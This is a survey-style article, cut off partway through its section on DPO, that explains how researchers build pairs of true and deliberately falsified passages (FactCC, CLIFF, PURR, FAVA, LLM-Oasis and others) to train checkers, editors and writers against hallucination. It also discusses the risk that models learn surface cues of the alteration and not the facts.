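# Training language models on altered factual paragraphs: does it teach truth or surface cues?

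## What is an altered paragraph, and why train on one?

An altered passage is a copy of a correct passage with one or more facts deliberately changed, for example by replacing a date, a name or a verb. Some papers call it a perturbed passage. The correct passage and its altered copy form a pair. Since at least 2019, researchers have trained language models on large collections of these pairs, hoping the models will catch more false statements or make fewer of them. The approach costs little because a program or another language model can make the changes. However, a model may learn to recognise traces of the alteration and learn nothing about whether the passage is true.

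The false statements at issue are usually called hallucinations. A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported but reads as plausible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Each was an ordinary date, so a reader who did not know Kalai could not have told that it was wrong.

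"False or unsupported" covers two different faults, and much of the literature on altered passages depends on distinguishing them. Source consistency is agreement of a text with a document supplied to the model, whether or not that document is true. Factual accuracy is agreement of a text with the world. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example of a summary that added accurate details missing from its source. A news article about asylum seekers in the European Union referred to "Mr Juncker", which a summarisation model turned into "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contained neither the title nor the first name, so a judge with only the article would mark the summary down, even though an encyclopedia would confirm both additions. Conversely, a summary that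 faithfully copies a newspaper's mistake is consistent with its source but false.

Researchers have not settled on names for this. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call any unsupported span in a summary a hallucination, and use "factual hallucination" for additions like Juncker's title. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the terms "faithfulness hallucinations" and "factuality hallucinations". *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, proposes reserving "hallucination" for conflicts with the model's input or training data, and "factuality" for conflicts with the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, say the confusion arose because the word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated,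 and only later spread to falsehoods in general. They propose that every evaluation state what it counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. This is also useful for altered passages, since "altered" only means "different from the original", and the original may itself be wrong.

Training on pairs is a form of fine-tuning. A language model first learns to predict the next word by training on an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting the trained model to a task, or making it more useful in general, by training it on additional data.

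### Steve Jobs, 1985

A concrete set of altered sentences comes from FACTOR, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) that Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, built at the company AI21 Labs. One item opens with text about Steve Jobs's long power struggle with Apple's board. Four continuations follow, here in paraphrase:

| Continuation | What changed | Label |
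|---|---|---|
| In 1985 Jobs was forced out of Apple | nothing: this is the original | true |
| In 1985 Jobs was forced out of NeXT | the company | false |
| In 1985 Jobs quit Apple | the verb | false |
| In 1988 Jobs was forced out of Apple | the year | false |

A biographer could argue about whether a man who has lost a fight with his board quits or gets pushed. But the "quit" version certainly contradicts the original, which is what Muhlgay and colleagues wanted it to do. Labeling it "false" assumes that the source text was right and that the changed sentence cannot also be right. Both assumptions look safe for the year 1988, but the second is less safe for the verb.

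FACTOR tests a model by the probability it assigns to each version. For an opening text $t$ and a continuation $c$ of $|c|$ tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the evaluator computes

$$\frac{\log p(c \mid t)}{|c|}$$

and counts the item as correct if the original continuation gets the highest value of the four. Dividing by length stops long sentences from losing merely because they are long, and random choice would score 25%.

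Muhlgay and colleagues require an altered sentence to be false, grammatical, and only a few edits away from the original. The last two requirements make the true and false versions hard to tell apart by anything other than the facts. They also prefer alterations that are internally consistent. For example, in the true sentence "They got married in 2010 and divorced in 2017", changing 2017 to 2019 tests whether a model has learned the date of the divorce. Changing it to 2009 tests only whether the model has learned that marriage comes before divorce, which requires no knowledge of the couple.

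They built the sets for testing. In their discussion, they suggest that adding false versions to training data "might also help" make models more factual, but they leave this to future work.

### Why researchers like pairs

The main advantage of altered paragraphs is that nobody has to look anything up to label them. Whoever changes 1985 to 1988 knows which copy is wrong, which word is wrong, and what the right word was. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019), an early and influential use of the idea, describes the benefit as large volumes of data "at a marginal cost".

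Collecting labels from people is slower. Kryściński and colleagues first tried to crowdsource a larger set of human judgements, but the annotators disagreed too much for the labels to be usable, so they annotated 1,434 examples themselves. They cite Falke and colleagues, who needed twelve annotations per example to reach an agreement coefficient of 0.75 on the same kind of task (1.0 would be perfect agreement). Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators, ran two pilot studies, and had three people judge each of 2,500 summaries. Those summaries covered only 500 of the 11,334 articles in their test set, because judging the rest would have cost too much.

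These annotators were mostly comparing a summary with an article in front of them, which is easier than checking claims against the world. Cao and colleagues had five people label 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries. When the article did not settle whether an item was right, they often had to check Wikipedia or use a search engine, and they labelled the item non-factual if they could not confirm or refute it online. Fine-tuning sets often contain tens of thousands of examples, and checking that many by hand would take a lot of work, which is why people use a program that swaps dates instead.

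Training on pairs also lets experimenters control how the true and false text differ. If a model trains on true passages from an encyclopedia and false ones from an internet forum, it can label them correctly by recognizing the source. The two Jobs sentences are about the same man, come from the same document, and differ by only one word, so the model has to use that difference to tell them apart.

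There is also a theoretical reason to think that telling true from false matters for writing. Kalai and colleagues consider a task they call Is-It-Valid: given a statement, say whether it is valid or an error, where half the examples are valid and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. One counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove, for a model fresh from its initial training on error-free text, that

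$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is the rate at which it misclassifies statements. The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of possible errors. It is small for a fact like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after initial training. So a model whose probabilities do not separate valid statements from errors must generate errors.

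The theorem gives a reason to take training on pairs seriously, but it doesn't prove that such training will reduce hallucination. The inequality implies that a model that is bad at telling true from false will also write badly, but it doesn't guarantee that a model that is good at this will write well. The classifier in the proof uses the writing model's own probabilities, so training a separate model to sort true from false would not change the bound on the writing model. The proof also draws its errors evenly from all possible errors, whereas an altered passage is a particular kind of error, one edit away from the truth.

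### Checker, editor, writer

Researchers train three kinds of model on altered passages.

A checker is a model trained to detect whether a text, or which part of it, is wrong. Given the 1988 sentence, it should output "false" or, better, mark "1988". Kryściński and colleagues trained a checker called FactCC, which takes a whole article and one sentence as input and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent with the article. A second version also highlights the words in the sentence that seem to be at fault and the related words in the article. FactCC checks only source consistency, and Kryściński and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that the article is true.

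An editor is a model trained to correct the errors in a text. Given the 1988 sentence, it should change 1988 to 1985 and leave the rest as it was. *FRED* (2025), a system for financial text, combines editing with checking. Its training examples contain reference material and an erroneous passage, and the target output is a minimally revised passage with the errors tagged and corrected. *CECOR* (2026) trains its editor on machine-generated faulty claims, so nobody has to write pairs of wrong and right versions by hand. A second round of training uses incorrect claims from fact-checking datasets and is meant to help the editor handle errors unlike the machine-generated ones.

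A writer is a model trained to produce text with fewer falsehoods. Training uses the altered passage as an example of what not to write, and raises the probability of the 1985 sentence relative to the 1988 sentence. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) includes an instruction for a language model to create such passages by rewriting a correct answer with two or three factual errors while keeping it fluent, confident and plausible.

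Success means something different for a checker, an editor and a writer. Training a good checker doesn't necessarily make a writer hallucinate less. An editor has to find the error and replace it, so it also needs access to the correct fact. A writer has no suspect sentence to inspect and isn't told which of the many details it is about to produce need care.

### Two rules that fit the same data

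After training, a checker could label every passage in the training set correctly by comparing each claim with the source or with what is known. For example, it would label a sentence false if it said Jobs left Apple in 1988, because he left in 1985. The checker could also get every label right by detecting traces that the alteration left in the text.

Such a mark is a surface cue, a feature of wording, length or style that predicts the true/false label without bearing on the facts. Suppose the language model that rewrote the verbs tended to choose short, blunt ones, so that verbs like "quit" appeared often in altered sentences and rarely in originals. A checker could then label the "quit" sentence correctly with no information about Jobs, Apple or 1985.

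Both rules score 100% on the training data, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. Testing on held-out passages does not help either if the same procedure made them and left the same marks. The rules give different results only on text where the mark and the falsehood do not always occur together. An inserted error is a false detail that a rule or a language model put into a text on purpose, while a natural error is one that a model or a person produced without being asked to. If a model's answer to a question about Jobs includes the false claim that he left Apple in 1986, that is a natural error, with no mark to spot. A checker that compares claims with facts would catch it, but one that looks for marks would miss it and would also flag some true sentences, such as one about somebody who really did quit.

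Keeping the subject and most of the wording the same in both versions removes many irrelevant differences. But if the alterations share some pattern, that pattern stands out because little else differs, and it correlates with the label across pairs.

The facts already stored in the model's parameters probably matter too. Suppose a pair is about an obscure person's birthday and comes with no source document. If the model never learned the date, it has nothing to compare the claim with, so it can only get the label right by memorising the pair or finding a surface cue. Training on many such pairs would seem to directly reward finding cues, however carefully the pairs were written.

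This problem is closely related to goal misgeneralisation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a failure in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises wrongly to new data. "Goal" is too strong a word for what a sentence classifier learns, but in both cases the model could learn more than one thing from the data, and the training score does not show which one it learned.

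A model could also rely on the cue when there is one and on the facts otherwise, or weigh the two together. The practical question is therefore how much of its accuracy remains without the cue. Models trained to edit or write could learn surface cues too. An editing model could learn to find the word that looks tampered with. A writing model trained to prefer originals to altered copies could learn to avoid the style of whatever made the alterations, and still get dates wrong in its own writing.

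## How are the altered paragraphs made?

Altering a passage involves two choices: which words to change and what to replace them with. In the oldest pipelines, a fixed rule makes both. Later pipelines use a language model to generate the replacement, and later still to pick the words to change as well. Some have a model write the entire passage, including the true version. As models do more of the work, the false text becomes more fluent and varied, but it is harder to be sure that it is false.

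People can also alter the text themselves. FEVER, a 2018 dataset, contains 185,445 claims that people wrote by modifying Wikipedia sentences. Annotators then judged each claim without knowing which sentence it came from, so the label did not depend on the writer's intention. Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truth or Mirage?* that all that work covered only about 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Several automatic pipelines cover far more text, but none of those described below has annotators check its whole training set this way.

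### Rules that swap and negate

Kryściński and colleagues built the training data for their checker, FactCC, from CNN/DailyMail news articles. Their program picks a random sentence from an article, translates it into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English, and stores both the original and the result as correct. The round trip usually changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

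Next, the program takes all the correct sentences, originals and paraphrases alike, and applies four rules to them:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |

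For negation, the program looks for an auxiliary verb such as "was" and adds or removes "not". For the entity and number swaps, a tagger marks every name and number in the sentence and in the article, and the program replaces one in the sentence with a random one from the article. Names of people, places and institutions all go into one pool, so a place can replace a person, as in an altered sentence where Bordeaux coaches an English football club. Dates and other numbers go into a second pool. Last, the program randomly duplicates or deletes a few words in both correct and incorrect sentences ("Snow was was predicted"), because machine-written summaries contain similar slips and the checker should not mistake them for factual errors.

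This produced 1,003,355 examples, of which 50.2% are labeled "inconsistent". Without the paraphrases, nearly every correct sentence would appear in its article almost word for word, and a checker could do well by searching for a match. The rules also introduce errors into the paraphrases, so a checker can't infer the label from rewording alone.

Kryściński and colleagues describe no check that the altered sentences are false. Negating a true sentence fairly reliably makes it false, but a swap is less reliable. If an article uses both "Charlton" and "Charlton Athletic", for example, exchanging one for the other could leave the sentence true.

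### Letting a model fill the gap

Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, made false summaries for training writers, in this case models that summarise news. They began with the reference summaries that come with two news collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. One such summary reports that a short-eared owl found emaciated in Flintshire is recovering, according to the RSPCA, a British animal charity. Cao and Wang used four methods to make it false:

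- **Swap.** The program replaces Flintshire with Bettisfield, another place in the article. Unlike FactCC's rule, this one only exchanges names of the same type, so a town cannot become a football coach.
- **Mask and fill.** The program blanks out the name, and BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, fills the blank without access to the article. The owl now turns up in "a field in South Yorkshire". A variant blanks out a relation as well as a name, and BART produces an owl "found dead in London".
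- **Regenerate.** The program keeps only the words before the name. A summarisation model, with the article as input, writes the rest: the owl is found in Nottinghamshire and is now at a wildlife centre.
- **Keep the model's own mistakes.** A summarisation model writes a summary from scratch, and the program keeps it as a false example if the model gave a low probability to the start of some name or number. Here the result is an injured golden owl in a former coal mine in Lancashire.

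The errors in the coal-mine summary are natural because nobody asked the model to make them, whereas the other three methods insert errors deliberately. On XSum, the smallest set has 360,795 summaries (masked names) and the largest has 993,694 (regenerated relations). The set of the model's own summaries has 401,112. Cao and Wang made extra true examples by translating the reference summaries into German and back, and discarded any result that introduced a new name or changed a quotation.

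The program keeps a masked or regenerated summary only if it contains a name or relation found in neither the article nor the reference. A summary can pass this filter without being false. For example, if BART had filled the blank with "Wales", the summary would have passed, although Flintshire is in Wales. Cao and Wang also warn that text written without the article can drift off topic, and a summarisation model can then easily tell it apart from the reference.

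LIM-RA, a checker from the cloud company AWS, uses a rule to find the words to replace and a model to write the replacement. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes two failures of an earlier checker, AlignScore, which scores a claim from 0 to 1 for agreement with a source. AlignScore gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled Napoleon's wife Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", but 0.02 to a correct claim about the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains, apparently because the claim had "2000 ft" where the source had "2,000 ft".

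Wang and colleagues built training data to address both failures. They took claims labelled as following from a document and used a tagger to find the names of people and organisations in them. The language model Mistral-7B then generated an altered name, which a program inserted into the claim. They preferred this to changing a letter at random because the model's version looks more like a real name. They found that prompting Mistral for only the new name gave better claims than prompting it to rewrite the whole sentence.

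Mistral changed some dates, times and quantities in ways that make the claim false, such as turning "100" into "101", and others in ways that leave it true, such as turning "100" into "one hundred". A checker trained on both can't treat every changed number as an error. Every altered name in the data, however, counts as wrong. The name and number examples total about 38,000, judging by the size of the training set with and without them.

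### Letting a model choose the error

*PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model more freedom. Training its editor required false statements, correct versions of them, and evidence for the corrections. For each of about 6,000 questions, a search engine finds web pages and a scoring model picks up to four relevant passages. GPT-3.5 summarises those passages into a clean statement, then corrupts it.

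The corruption prompt asks for a set number of changes. The model first lists the changes it will make, then writes the altered text. In one example, the altered text makes Dan Campbell assistant coach of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, instead of head coach. It also changes his 23 years in the league to 19 and his 11 years as a player to 7. His 12 years of coaching are unchanged, so the altered figures still add up (7 + 12 = 19).

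Some of the corruptions are flawed, even among the samples that Chen and colleagues wrote into the prompt to show GPT-3.5 what they wanted. One concerns *The Grapes of Wrath*, John Steinbeck's novel about a family that leaves Oklahoma for California in the Great Depression. The sample changes the publication date from 1939 to 1937 and makes Steinbeck British, which are both clear errors. But it also changes the book's subject to class discrimination, which plenty of readers would accept as a fair description. This change removes the family and the journey, although the instruction was not to remove any information. In another sample, a man files charges against himself, which readers can tell is wrong without checking a source.

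Chen and colleagues inspected some of the clean summaries and found them faithful to the evidence, but they don't report inspecting the corruptions. The whole set of 6,000 cost about $250 to make.

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, also trained an editor, called FAVA, but they specified which kinds of error to insert. They distinguish six types, which they illustrate with the footballer Lionel Messi:

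- **Entity:** one name, date or similar item is wrong, such as the day of his birth.
- **Relation:** a verb, preposition or adjective is wrong. Messi acquired the club PSG, instead of the other way round.
- **Contradictory sentence:** evidence contradicts the whole sentence, and changing a phrase would not fix it. Messi was never captain of Argentina.
- **Invented:** the sentence concerns something that does not exist, such as Messi's "famous airplane kick".
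- **Subjective:** the sentence is an opinion. Messi is the best player in the world.
- **Unverifiable:** the sentence states a fact that no search can settle. Messi likes to sing to his family.

Subjective and unverifiable sentences need not be false. They count as errors here because the evidence doesn't support them.

ChatGPT first rewrites a Wikipedia passage in a random genre, such as a blog post, a speech or a text message. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserts errors one type at a time, keeping the earlier ones, and tags each error with its type. A program removes the tags to leave a false passage, and discards cases where the model changed something without tagging it. Mishra and colleagues chose to insert one type at a time because the March 2023 version of ChatGPT confused the types when it had to insert several at once. They made 35,074 examples, about 30,000 from Wikipedia passages and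 5,000 from question-and-answer pairs, for about $3,000. The Wikipedia examples contain an average of 3.1 errors each.

One passage describes the knapsack problem, a mathematical puzzle in which one chooses items to maximise their total value without exceeding a weight limit. In the altered version, one maximises their total weight instead. This is a good error because the false sentence describes a different but real problem. The errors in a passage about the arcade game *Solvalou* are less subtle. The 3DO Interactive Multiplayer console becomes the "Singleplayer", and an added sentence describes the game as a masterpiece that revolutionised the industry.

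Mishra and colleagues had people rate 50 of the examples from 0 to 2. The examples averaged 1.66 for whether the errors fitted their assigned types and 1.36 for whether the errors were realistic and different from the samples in the prompt. Examples made with a single request scored 1.1 and 0.9 on the same two measures. A score of 1 meant that at least half the errors in a passage met the standard, so a fair number of the errors probably did not look realistic to the raters.

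### Writing both versions from scratch

If a person writes the true text and a model writes the false one, a checker can learn to recognise the model's style. LLM-Oasis, the dataset that Scirè and colleagues built, has GPT-4 write both. They took a passage of five sentences from each of about 80,000 of the most visited English Wikipedia pages, and gave GPT-4 a single prompt with four steps:

1. Break the passage into short claims, each of which makes sense alone.
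2. Alter the most relevant claim so that it contains a subtle but critical error.
3. Write a paraphrase of the passage from the true claims.
4. Write the passage again with the false claim in it, and otherwise keep it as close to the paraphrase as possible.

One passage says that the Amazon rainforest spans nine nations and that Brazil contains 60% of it. GPT-4 extracts five claims from the passage and changes the last one. The two finished texts differ only at the end, where the true one has "with Brazil housing 60% of the rainforest" and the false one puts the majority in Peru. The false version sounds reasonable because Peru does contain part of the Amazon.

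The dataset has 81,275 of these pairs. Each passage has eight claims on average, one of which is false in the altered version. The dataset also supplies data for training a model to check single claims against a text. The claim about Peru contradicts the true passage but agrees with the false one, so its label depends on which passage it is paired with. A model trained on both cases has to compare the claim with the text, because relying only on knowledge of where the Amazon is would give the wrong answer half the time.

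Scirè and colleagues told GPT-4 not to change names, dates or numbers, or simply negate a verb. GPT-4 seems to have broken this rule when it replaced Brazil with Peru. The rule was meant to exclude trivial errors, but it also excludes some of the edits that are most certain to be false. Five linguists checked 1,750 altered claims and accepted 98.55% of them. The rejected claims tended to have single-word changes that left the meaning intact. For example, one edit replaced "authored" with "wrote" in a claim about a reporter's article, and another replaced "milder" with "warmer" in a claim comparing Washington's winters with New York's.

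If that sample is representative, roughly 1,200 of the 81,275 "false" claims are still true. The linguists accepted a smaller share of the finished texts, 90.36% of the true ones and 89.20% of the false ones. GPT-4 had occasionally left out a detail, such as the month in a date. Scirè and colleagues removed the faulty items from a test set of about 2,000 but didn't inspect the much larger training set in this way. Although GPT-4 wrote both versions, the false texts average 86.5 tokens and the true ones 82.9, so length is a weak clue to the label.

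### Adding a detail that may be true

The errors described so far are all false or unsupported by design. *Entity Embelishment Mitigation in LLMs Output with Noisy Synthetic Dataset for Alignment* (Galeshchuk, 2024), a paper from a workshop on Ukrainian language processing, addresses a milder problem. Summarisation models tend to add a few words of information about a person or company that the article doesn't give. Galeshchuk calls this entity embellishment and built a dataset to train models not to do it.

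Galeshchuk first trained the language model Llama 2 to summarise Ukrainian-language BBC news articles, and then had it summarise 1,239 articles it had not seen. A tagger found the first name mentioned in each summary, and GPT-4 added up to four words about it. For example, GPT-4 described mayor Klitschko as "a former boxer" in a summary where he talks about street art in Kyiv. Training then raised the probability of the reference summary relative to the embellished one.

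Vitali Klitschko is a former boxer, so the added detail is true. Its only fault, as with Juncker's title, is that the source article doesn't support it. A text-generating model trained on such data could learn to stick to the article, but the training wouldn't teach it which statements about Klitschko are true, and might make it less likely to state true ones.

The two summaries in each example also differ in more than the added words. The rejected text is Llama's summary with a detail from GPT-4 inserted, and the preferred text is the dataset's reference summary. They may differ in their choice of facts, order and style, and the writer could learn from any of those differences. Galeshchuk dropped articles whose reference summary had fewer than 20 words so that the writer would not simply learn to prefer short summaries. If the preferred text had been Llama's summary without the boxer, the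 embellishment would have been the only difference, although that summary might have contained errors of its own.

### Steve Jobs in three pipelines

Suppose an article contains the sentences "In 1985 Jobs was forced out of Apple. He founded NeXT, which Apple bought in 1997." The versions below were written by hand following each pipeline's instructions, so a real run would give different wording.

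FactCC's program might pick the sentence about 1985. Back-translation could turn it into "Jobs was pushed out of Apple in 1985", which is still correct. Negation gives "In 1985 Jobs wasn't forced out of Apple". The number swap changes 1985 to 1997, the only other year in the article. The entity swap could give a plausible error, "In 1985 Jobs was forced out of NeXT", or a strange one, "In 1985 NeXT was forced out of Apple". The pronoun rule does nothing because the sentence has no pronoun.

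In FAVA's pipeline, ChatGPT might first turn both sentences into a social media post. It could then change the year to 1988 (entity), say that Apple promoted Jobs (relation), say that he spent his whole career there (contradictory sentence), or add that the board had made the worst decision in business history (subjective). GPT-4 could add that he left behind a finished computer called the Apple Halo (invented) or that he hummed on the drive home (unverifiable). The same post might contain several of these changes.

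For LLM-Oasis, GPT-4 would list the claims and look for one to falsify. The rules bar it from changing 1985, Apple or Jobs, and from writing "was not forced out". An obvious remaining choice is "Jobs left Apple by his own choice in 1985". That is subtle and fluent, but it is as open to dispute as "quit" was in the FACTOR item, and changing 1985 to 1988, which would be safer, is against the rules.

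The same trade-off runs through the whole group. The judgements in the last column rest on the published samples.

| Data | Who writes the false text | Is the true text rewritten too? | Errors covered | How the makers verified that the edit is false | How hard it is to spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Rules | Partly, by back-translation | Negation, names, numbers, pronouns | No check described | Often easy: odd names and pronouns |
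| CLIFF | Rules, BART or a summarisation model | Partly, by back-translation | Names and relations, plus the model's own mistakes | Filters for new names or relations, or for low probability | Varies: masked text can drift off topic |
| LIM-RA | Mistral-7B, one name or number at a time | Numbers only | Names, dates, times, quantities | No check described | Hard without the source |
| PURR | GPT-3.5 | Yes: GPT-3.5 writes the clean statement | Dates, names, roles, quantities | No check described | From very hard to absurd |
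| FAVA | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Yes, by ChatGPT in a new genre | Six types, including opinions | People rated 50 examples | Mixed: praise and invented prizes stand out |
| LLM-Oasis | GPT-4 | Yes, by GPT-4 | One altered claim, in principle no names or numbers | Linguists checked 1,750 claims | Hard: one claim in about eight |
| Galeshchuk | Llama 2, then GPT-4 | No: the reference summary stays as it is | Added details about a name | None: the detail may be true | Easy with the article, hard without it |

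### Do inserted errors resemble real ones?

Kryściński and colleagues chose their rules after studying the mistakes of summarisation models, which most often got names, numbers and pronouns wrong. But these mistakes take many forms. One of their articles reports that police want to extradite a woman named Nyia Parler, whose quadriplegic son was left in the woods. A model's summary called her "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler", which gives the right name but merges two people into one. A program that replaces one name with another could produce this error only by luck. When the researchers examined their checker's mistakes, they found that most involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to write down as rules.

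Cao and Wang had two people mark the errors in 600 summaries by the summarisation models BART and PEGASUS. The annotators separated errors that garble something in the article from errors that add outside material Wikipedia doesn't support. The second kind was more common in both news collections. On XSum, it appeared in 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's. A swap that takes its replacement from the article can't produce this kind of error, so Cao and Wang added the masked and regenerated versions.

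FAVA covers more types, but in unrealistic proportions. Mishra and colleagues had people label the errors in real answers from ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2, so one can compare natural errors with those they inserted:

| Error type | Inserted errors | Natural errors, Llama 2 70B | Natural errors, breakdown in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 21.2% | 55.7% | 28.4% |
| Relation | 19.9% | 2.8% | 2% |
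| Contradictory sentence | 15.3% | 19.9% | 6.1% |
| Invented | 14.6% | 9.5% | 3% |
| Subjective | 14.1% | 5.8% | 20.2% |
| Unverifiable | 14.9% | 6.3% | 40.3% |

The appendix presents its figures as covering all the annotations, but they do not match the main text, which puts entity errors at 48.3% overall, so it is unclear how common unverifiable statements are. In both breakdowns, relation errors make up only a few per cent of the natural errors, compared with a fifth of the inserted ones. Spreading the inserted errors evenly across types gives the editor practice at fixing relation errors, which it would otherwise almost never see, but it could also teach the editor to flag verbs as errors too often.

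Inserted errors also differ from natural ones, less visibly, in where they fall. Cao and Wang found that BART tends to assign low probability to the start of a wrong name. In a summary about the footballer Wayne Rooney, it gave a probability of 0.92 to "Wayne", which was correct although the article did not contain it, and only 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", which was wrong. Natural errors therefore seem to cluster around facts the model has not learned well. FactCC's program chooses its targets at random, and GPT-4 chooses the most relevant claim for LLM-Oasis. Neither choice depends on which facts the model being trained has difficulty with. The one error in an altered passage could therefore be in a fact that the model has already learned well, while the facts it tends to get wrong are left unchanged.

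Using natural errors instead of inserted ones would require someone to label them, and annotators disagree here too. Cao and Wang's two annotators reached an agreement coefficient of only 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail. The linguists who checked LLM-Oasis reached 0.84 on whether an altered claim was false. Their task was easier because they could compare the altered claim with the original, but inserting errors is what makes that comparison possible. It also lets an experimenter choose the number and type of errors.

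Cao and Wang tried to get natural errors without paying for labels by using low probabilities to choose which summaries to keep. They compared this method with their annotators' judgements using the F1 score, which is 1 if a method finds every error and raises no false alarms. It scored 0.74 on XSum and 0.40 on CNN/DailyMail. The errors in these summaries are fully realistic, but on CNN/DailyMail the method often misidentified which summaries contained one.

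## How does a model learn from the pairs?

A training program computes a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, on a batch of examples. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Models trained as checkers or editors receive the altered passage as input and never have to produce it. A model trained as a writer could produce the altered passage, so reducing its loss has to make that less likely.

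### Labelling and correcting

The simplest objective is classification. Let $y$ be 1 if a passage is altered and 0 if it is the original, and let $q$ be the probability that the checker gives to "altered". The usual loss is

$$L = -\,y\log q \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-q).$$

If the checker outputs $q = 0.9$ for the 1988 version of the Jobs sentence, the loss is 0.11 (using natural logarithms). If it outputs 0.9 for the 1985 version, the loss is 2.30. The label covers the whole passage, so when a 200-word passage has one wrong year, the loss doesn't show where the error is. The checker can learn this only by comparing many examples.

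A checker that marks the error gets a label for every token. For a passage of $N$ tokens with labels $l_1,\dots,l_N$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(l_n \mid \text{text up to token } n).$$

In the altered Jobs sentence, the label for "1988" is "wrong" and all the others are "right". *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with a loss of this form, though for a different purpose. About 11% of its labels were positive, marking names, dates and other details that need exact wording, whether or not they are correct. Wrong tokens in an altered passage can be much rarer. If one token in 200 is wrong, a checker that labels every token "right" is 99.5% accurate.

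An editor learns to produce the original passage from the altered one. Write $y$ for the original, now a sequence of $T$ tokens, $\tilde y$ for the altered copy and $s$ for the source document, if there is one. Then

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, \tilde y,\, s),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Most of this task is copying. The only hard token in the Jobs sentence is the year. The training set also needs some unaltered passages, because otherwise the editor could learn that every passage contains something to change.

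### CLIFF's contrastive loss

Summarisation models normally train on a loss like the editor's, with the article as input and the reference summary as output, so this training includes no wrong summaries. Cao and Wang keep this loss and add a second one that compares the model's internal representations of correct and altered summaries.

For an article $x$, let $P$ be the set of correct summaries (the reference and its back-translation) and $N$ the set of altered ones. The model turns each summary $y_i$ into a vector $h_i$, taken from its last layer. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of $h_i$ and $h_j$, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For two correct summaries $y_i$ and $y_j$, the contrastive loss has the term

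$$\ell_{ij} = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every summary in $P$ and $N$ except $y_i$. The loss for the whole article is the sum of these terms over each pair of correct summaries, taken in both orders, divided by the number of pairs. The constant $\tau$, which Cao and Wang set to 1, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

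Suppose there is one altered summary, and the reference has a similarity of 0.9 both to its back-translation and to the altered copy. The fraction is then one half, and this term of the loss is 0.69. If training reduces the similarity to the altered copy to 0 and leaves the other at 0.9, the fraction rises to 0.71 and the term falls to 0.34. Over all articles these losses sum to $\mathcal L_{CL}$, and the model trains on

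$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{CE} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{CL},$$

where $\mathcal L_{CE}$ is the ordinary summarisation loss and $\lambda$ is 1.

Cao and Wang tried computing $h_i$ as an average over all tokens, as an average over names only, and from the last token alone. A single wrong name in a 20-token summary has a weight of one twentieth in the average over all tokens and considerably more in the average over names.

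The contrastive term changes the vectors from which the model computes its next-word probabilities, rather than directly lowering the probability of an altered summary. Cao and Wang report more factual summaries with this method than with one that penalises the wrong text directly. But the model can use any difference between correct and altered summaries to separate their vectors. If the altered ones tend to drift off topic, separating them by topic also lowers the loss.

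### DPO on the Steve Jobs pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on the probabilities themselves. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* gives the standard formula. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen text (here the correct passage) and $y_l$ the rejected text (the altered one). The model in training assigns them probabilities $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model, assigns $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO computes a margin

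$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} \;-\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big].$$

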